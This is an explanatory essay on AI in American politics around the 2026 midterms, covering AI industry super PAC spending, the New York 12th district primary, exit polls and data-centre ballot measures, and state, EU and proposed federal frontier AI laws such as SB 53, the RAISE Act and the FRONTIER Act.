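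AI could come to matter more to voters through issues they already care about. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI. A truck driver who expects self-driving lorries to take his job may vote on AI without thinking of it as a separate issue. But legislators who respond to these concerns might protect jobs or block data centres without addressing the testing of dangerous models. The November 2026 exit polls give a more direct measure of how many people voted on AI.

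### Voting, writing, joining and giving

People who want to influence AI policy by voting should pay attention to primaries and state elections. Suppose 50,000 people vote in a party's primary in a safe district, and the race is evenly matched but hard to predict, with a standard deviation of 10 points. One vote has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of deciding that primary, compared with 1 in 685,000 in the general election, which the party expects to win with 60 per cent. In an evenly matched state legislative race with 10,000 voters and the original 4-point standard deviation, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Gelman similarly points out that people in safe presidential states usually have close local races to vote in.

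Writing or calling can influence a legislator whose seat is safe. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill that asked constituents to call their state legislators. The researchers chose at random which legislators would receive calls. *Call Your Legislator* (2015) reported that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

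This is a large effect for so little effort, but it came from an organised series of calls, so one letter would presumably do less. The bill was also popular, and no industry with billions of dollars at stake was lobbying against it. A call about AI is most likely to help if it concerns a specific bill and the legislator has not yet taken a position.

Joining a group makes such campaigns possible, and the group's staff can read amendments that its members never would. Gilens and Page found that mass-membership groups had influence of their own. But the estimated effect of business groups was nearly twice as large, and the positions of interest groups as a whole did not match what average citizens wanted. Membership is probably the best option for someone with a strong view on AI and little time, though no experiment has compared it with the alternatives.

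Donating to campaigns helps people get access to officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Its emails randomly described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors.

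The experiment measured meetings, so it does not show whether donors change how members vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of that question in 2003. In three-quarters of the tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against what donors wanted. Money may still influence decisions made without a recorded vote, such as which bills a committee takes up.

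In 2025–26, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, while super PACs could spend unlimited sums. An AI company can therefore outdo an ordinary voter more easily by giving money than by any of the other three methods.

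## AI in the American elections of 2026

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, in the first national election in which many voters gave AI as a reason for their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University told Birnbaum and Allison that this was the "first AI election from a substantive perspective" (*Data centres to deepfakes*).

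AI companies and their investors had been preparing for more than a year. They worked mainly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

### Two networks with money from AI

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state AI laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model it followed, Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Fairshake built a huge fund, attacked candidates who favoured rules it disliked, and helped allies in both parties. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noticed early that AI was harder to defend this way. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas anger about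 AI was already spreading in both parties.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The table combines donor figures from Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) with results from NDTV Profit.

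| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, $100 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million; some undisclosed donors |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
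| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Anthropic made its gift on the condition that nobody spend it on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has also invested in OpenAI, so people with a stake in AI companies paid for much of the campaign on both sides. The two networks disagreed about how strictly to regulate the industry, but neither wanted to stop it, and voters who did had no network of comparable size.

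Voters also often didn't know that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes two ads paid for by AI super PACs. One used a quotation from Trump to praise a Utah Republican, and the other praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found that ads in many races likewise didn't mention the donors' aims.

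Disclosure might have changed some votes. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. But a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll, and people may overstate how much knowing this would affect them.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that this hid which consultants and advertisers the network was paying. The network says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission could not act on the complaint because it had too few members for a quorum.

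All this weakens but does not refute the claim that voters were in charge. Voters made the final choice between the candidates, but AI money influenced which candidates they had heard of, especially in primaries, and many voters could not have known about that influence.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to replace Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. The district covers much of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary's winner would probably win the seat, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

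Leading the Future made Bores its first target the next month, when he was far from the lead in a crowded field. In an early advertisement, the group warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores used the attacks to present himself as the candidate the industry feared. Before the vote, both Weigel and WUWM thought the attention was helping him.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. A separate super PAC, backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million to help Bores's colleague Micah Lasher.

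Lasher won on 23 June 2026. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, he had 39.1 per cent, Bores 35 per cent and Jack Schlossberg 11 per cent, according to HR NEWS (2026). Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul had endorsed Lasher.

The result is weak evidence that AI money can remove an opponent. Bores's allies spent nearly twice as much on him as Leading the Future spent against him, and the party's leaders backed Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat, it failed. It may have had more success warning other legislators, but nobody has measured how many stayed quiet as a result.

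The victory also cost the network a second $25 million that Brockman had planned to give it. Many OpenAI employees objected to the donation after the Bores race, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal messages. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans to make the donation and spoke of "so much of a distraction". OpenAI's employees, who had helped bring Altman back in 2023, had now changed how the company's president spent his own money.

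Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in mid-October that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Where the money went

After the primaries, both networks spent much less. Sledge compared federal election records with independent ratings of how close each race was. By late October the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and about $8.5 million on the general election. Only 5 per cent of the total had gone to contested general-election races.

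Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of the general-election total, 31 per cent of it on competitive races. It had entered such races only to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The network went on to spend more before polling day, so the final share in competitive races was probably somewhat higher than 5 per cent.

Critics and rivals suggested that the networks preferred primaries because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that Leading the Future gave a different reason. The group thought money had more effect in primaries because candidates could still become known and had not settled on an AI policy. Both explanations could be true.

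The network's 41 winners are weak evidence of its influence, because a donor who backed 48 candidates, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning, would expect about 46 victories without changing any votes. The primaries are a better test. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic nomination in Illinois, and it backed several successful Republicans in Texas, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

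Even in primaries, the network often chose candidates who were already strong. Al Olszewski, who lost the Republican primary in Montana's 1st district by 30 points, told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" after the network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent, Aaron Flint. But Trump had endorsed Flint, so the money was not Flint's only advantage.

Flint then lost in November, in a district that had looked reliably Republican. Graham also lost, although two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

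### What voters told the exit polls

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives the same total of 56 per cent, but for "AI and data centers". In the poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

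If the first question paired AI with data centres, the answers cannot show which one mattered. Someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of AI systems would have given the same answer. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that in an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. A broad distrust of AI or its makers was expressed by 13 per cent.

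A voter can also call several issues "major". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. This agreement may mean little, because the two broadcasters have shared an exit poll in past elections and may be reporting the same interviews. Most Republicans in the CBS results opposed a data centre near them and still voted Republican.

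The 56 per cent therefore measures how many people had AI or data centres in mind. It is far higher than the autumn polls on voters' priorities suggested, but it doesn't measure how many of those people would otherwise have chosen a different candidate.

### The votes on data centres

Local ballots gave people a more direct say. Voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Ballotpedia's count, which covers the whole year and which Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*, voters favoured new limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided.

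About half of the measures were in Ohio. The others were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Their contents varied a good deal.

| Place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Granville, Ohio | Bans all data centres | Passed with over 82% |
| Hubbard and Urbana, Ohio | Ban data centres | Passed with 76–77% |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Bans those above 25 megawatts | Passed with over 78% |
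| Communities in Maine | Pause construction, in several cases for 180 days | Passed |
| A community in Kansas | Bans for ten years those using over 100,000 gallons of water a day; only a public vote can reverse it | Passed |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Would have required public hearings before approval of large industrial projects | Failed |

The Ohio results come from Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* and from Engadget. The information on the Kansas measure comes from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

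The most common kind of measure, particularly in the Midwest, limited data centres to 25 megawatts. That would rule out AI sites as large as the one Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, which could grow to 1,000 megawatts. Sunbury's vote blocked a $2 billion data centre Amazon had planned. But each measure applies only within one community, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review adds that existing data centres may benefit, because they will face less new competition and can charge higher rents.

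Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners learned in August that they were 20 valid signatures short of the 212 they needed. They collected more just before the deadline and finished with 229. More than 76 per cent of voters then backed their limit. The few residents who gathered signatures had more influence there than almost any voter has over Congress.

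The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Nobody seems to have checked that figure. Truthdig reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, ordered about $5 million of advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The Ohio advertisements promoted the jobs that data centres bring, but every restriction on Ohio's ballots passed.

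The measures are strong evidence of what these communities wanted, but few Americans voted on them. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, 77 per cent of them in favour of restrictions. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in a midterm, so fewer than 3 in 1,000 voted on these measures. Those who did lived in places where opposition was already strong enough to get a measure onto the ballot. The measures also do not regulate the models themselves.

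### How much AI changed the result

Democrats gained almost everywhere, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI or data centres. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump. Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most voters disapproved of his tariffs, his immigration enforcement and military action against Iran.

In this swing, party seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's own position on AI. If voters had mainly been punishing opposition to regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. But in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan reports. There were few such races, however, and some voters may have blamed every Republican for Trump's support of the industry.

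A swing against Republicans cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates the AI industry backs, spent over $1 million against him, but a single race is not enough to show that the money caused his loss.

Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winners who had called for a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. But they don't say how many candidates called for one and lost, and many Democrats would have won in 2026 on almost any platform.

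The August survey provides somewhat better evidence. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party loyalty, ideology and demographic differences. But people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may have come to dislike data centres because he praised them.

Politicians in both parties evidently believed data centres could cost them votes. Trump called them "absolutely beautiful", but a super PAC tied to him sent a leaflet accusing a Democrat in North Carolina of being open to them, according to Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers*. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters the halt was in name only.

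Politicians' fear of voters may affect policy even if AI decided few races. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. His group wants that to be true, but the behaviour of Abbott and of Trump's super PAC supports his prediction, at least on data centres.

### What the winners have done since

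Some winners have already disagreed with the people who helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI regulations, which the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". His disagreement is smaller, because the network also wants a federal law, though a light one.

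The winning candidates Public First supported include Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws. Newly elected members do not take office until January 2027, so nearly all the activity in Congress has come from sitting members. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen had joined by the end of the month. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails or someone breaks into it. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, and two Democrats have published an outline for a bill. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting another bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Lau and colleagues report.

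Democrats have not agreed on who in Congress should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against one, because it would take work away from them. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers.

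Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, responded to the results by noting that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes even if every Democrat agreed. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

This makes spending on safe seats look more sensible than it did on election night. Matt Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the networks may want "a few friends in Congress", since stopping a law takes fewer people than passing one. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass a law that overrides the states' AI rules. That would need 60 votes too, and until it passes, the states can keep enforcing their own rules.

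## What legislatures have made law, and how quickly

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2025. These laws are the best evidence of whether legislatures are too slow, too ignorant or too easily swayed by industry to restrain AI.

### From first proposal to first duty

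| Law | First proposed | Final approval | First enforceable duty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | December 2022 | May 2024 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 32 months; 44 to the first possible fine |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | Registration from November 2026; most duties from January 2027 | 20 to 22 months |
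| Illinois's SB 315 | 2025–26 session | 2026 | Probably January 2027 | Up to 24 months |

The European row starts with the member states' negotiating position because the Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on these models. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 before a federal draft appeared on 4 June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois bills passed in spring take effect in January unless the act sets another date.

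AI models became far more capable during these delays. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In its January 2026 figures, that length rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released three months after the European starting date, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in the month the European duties began. In the year SB 53 took, it rose about fivefold, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the recent figures by up to a fifth.

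Much of the delay came after legislators had voted. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in about three months, but the governor took another six to sign it, and most of its duties start a year after that. The EU waited 15 months after final approval to apply its rules and 27 months to allow fines, to give companies and officials time to prepare. California allowed three months, so a long grace period is a choice. Waiting does less harm to a basic duty to report incidents than to detailed technical rules, which go out of date sooner.

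Legislators can also postpone a duty before it starts. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Postponing the rules took about eight months, compared with more than three years to adopt them.

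### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

| | EU rules | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
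|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | No | No |
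| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 makes safety frameworks binding on large developers by letting the state fine those that break their own. But each developer still chooses its danger levels and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking the law.

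A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue. The EU can impose much larger fines, such as €600 million on a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

California's most prominent case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.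 OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

The case shows that officials don't have to wait for a law about AI. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a court could take years to decide.

### How two bills lost the power to block a release

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required them to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down.

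OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, some requested by Anthropic, that dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of their uses.

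Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which Wiener used to write SB 53. The new bill kept the published frameworks and incident reports but dropped the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it at first, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

New York's RAISE Act lost the same power after legislators had passed it. The bill they passed in June 2025 barred the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and in December she signed the bill on condition that legislators amend it. Most of the final text follows SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines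 by 90%, but they kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office to oversee developers.

In both states, elected legislators voted for a power to block dangerous releases, and the governor removed it. This suggests that an industry may find it easier to persuade one person with a veto than a whole legislature, though it doesn't prove that lobbying decided either outcome. Newsom's objection had some merit, since a smaller model used in a hospital can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements, but neither governor replaced the power with a better one.

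### Industry influence and official expertise

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. The study reports their opinions about how influence works and did not measure how often it succeeds.

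The European negotiations offer a more direct test of companies' influence over legislation. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, and the Parliament's text that month did not treat them that way. Later that year France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from a former French digital minister who was one of its shareholders. The law passed with binding rules, but lobbying had weakened it, and the strictest rules cover only the most capable models.

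A government can also depend on an industry without any lobbying. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, perhaps in part because Attorney General Bonta is elected separately from the governor, which may make him freer to confront a company that the budget relies on.

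Legislators are less open to the charge that they don't understand AI than the agencies that must apply their laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the House's work on an AI safety bill, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. Politicians without such a background can get advice, as Newsom did from his working group.

Agencies have more trouble hiring people and finishing the work. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2023) found that fewer than 1 in 100 new AI PhDs in North America took government jobs, while about two-thirds went into industry. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked whether federal agencies had met 45 requirements in earlier American laws and orders on AI. They could publicly verify compliance with fewer than 40 per cent. Some agencies may have complied without saying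 so, but the result suggests that a law giving officials a long list of new tasks may not be fully carried out.

In 2025, Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The European AI Office reported more than 125 staff that year, though many worked on research funding and industrial policy instead of enforcement.

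### The fight over state laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI by adding a ten-year ban to a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. In November, President Trump and House leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), but that attempt also failed.

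Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

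In a framework dated 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a federal AI law that would protect children, consumers and creators and override state laws that "impose undue burdens". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. States would keep their general consumer laws and their say over where companies build data centres.

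The administration has influenced state legislatures even without a statute. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican bill on frontier models was "unfixable". The bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

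Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on the suits, so the threat of losing may have been enough to prompt the change. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same month despite an industry request for a veto.

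The industry mainly argues that complying with many different laws is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025. It estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

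Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, points out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. He also warns that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

States reply that they acted because Congress did not, and that they can test different approaches before Congress chooses one. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the debate that Keith describes. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and have states handle matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

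Schruers has a strong case where two laws make contradictory demands, but the frontier laws mostly don't. New York copied most of California's text, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours can meet both states' ordinary deadlines. The companies with the heaviest duties are among the richest in the country. The cost to small businesses is a reason to harmonise rules on chatbots or hiring software, but it has little bearing on SB 53.

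### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 that combined frontier safety with research, education and workforce measures. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, objected that it turned the states' minimum protections into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported the draft.

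Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte as saying, "It is a frustratingly slow process."

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

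| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; register; undergo a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks |
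| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously |

Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is a far stronger deterrent than California's fine.

The bill's most important provision would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model. The power applies to an imminent "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The process has four steps:

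1. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without such a report.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
3. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a fresh finding.
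4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to federal court.

Under the bill, an order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

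This is close to the "statutory process" that Anthropic asked for after the June export-control order. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and what the developer must do to end it, and Congress would receive a copy. No federal official could use another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill requires verifiers to judge whether a developer's safeguards are "acceptable", which it defines as good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the democratic argument, only elected representatives should make that judgment. A verifier that judged wrongly would be immune from almost all lawsuits.

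The regulator would be new and possibly overloaded. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would also license verifiers, review every incident report and advise on emergency orders. The bill lets the office collect fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The June draft had offered the federal testing centre $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Without similar funding, the new office could lack the staff to use its powers well.

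### From full to floor preemption

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, children's safety and matters such as fraud. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the clause targeted.

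On 19 November 2026, after the election, Trahan published a summary that changes this to floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The bill requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, so it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours.

Some state laws would be harder to compare with the federal one. If a state required stricter audits but applied them to fewer companies, a court would have to decide whether its law was "more protective". A federal floor would also leave in place most of the variation between state laws that the industry wants to remove. But a weak federal law could not override a stronger state one, which makes a compromise in Congress less risky for people who want strict rules.

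Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

### What could pass

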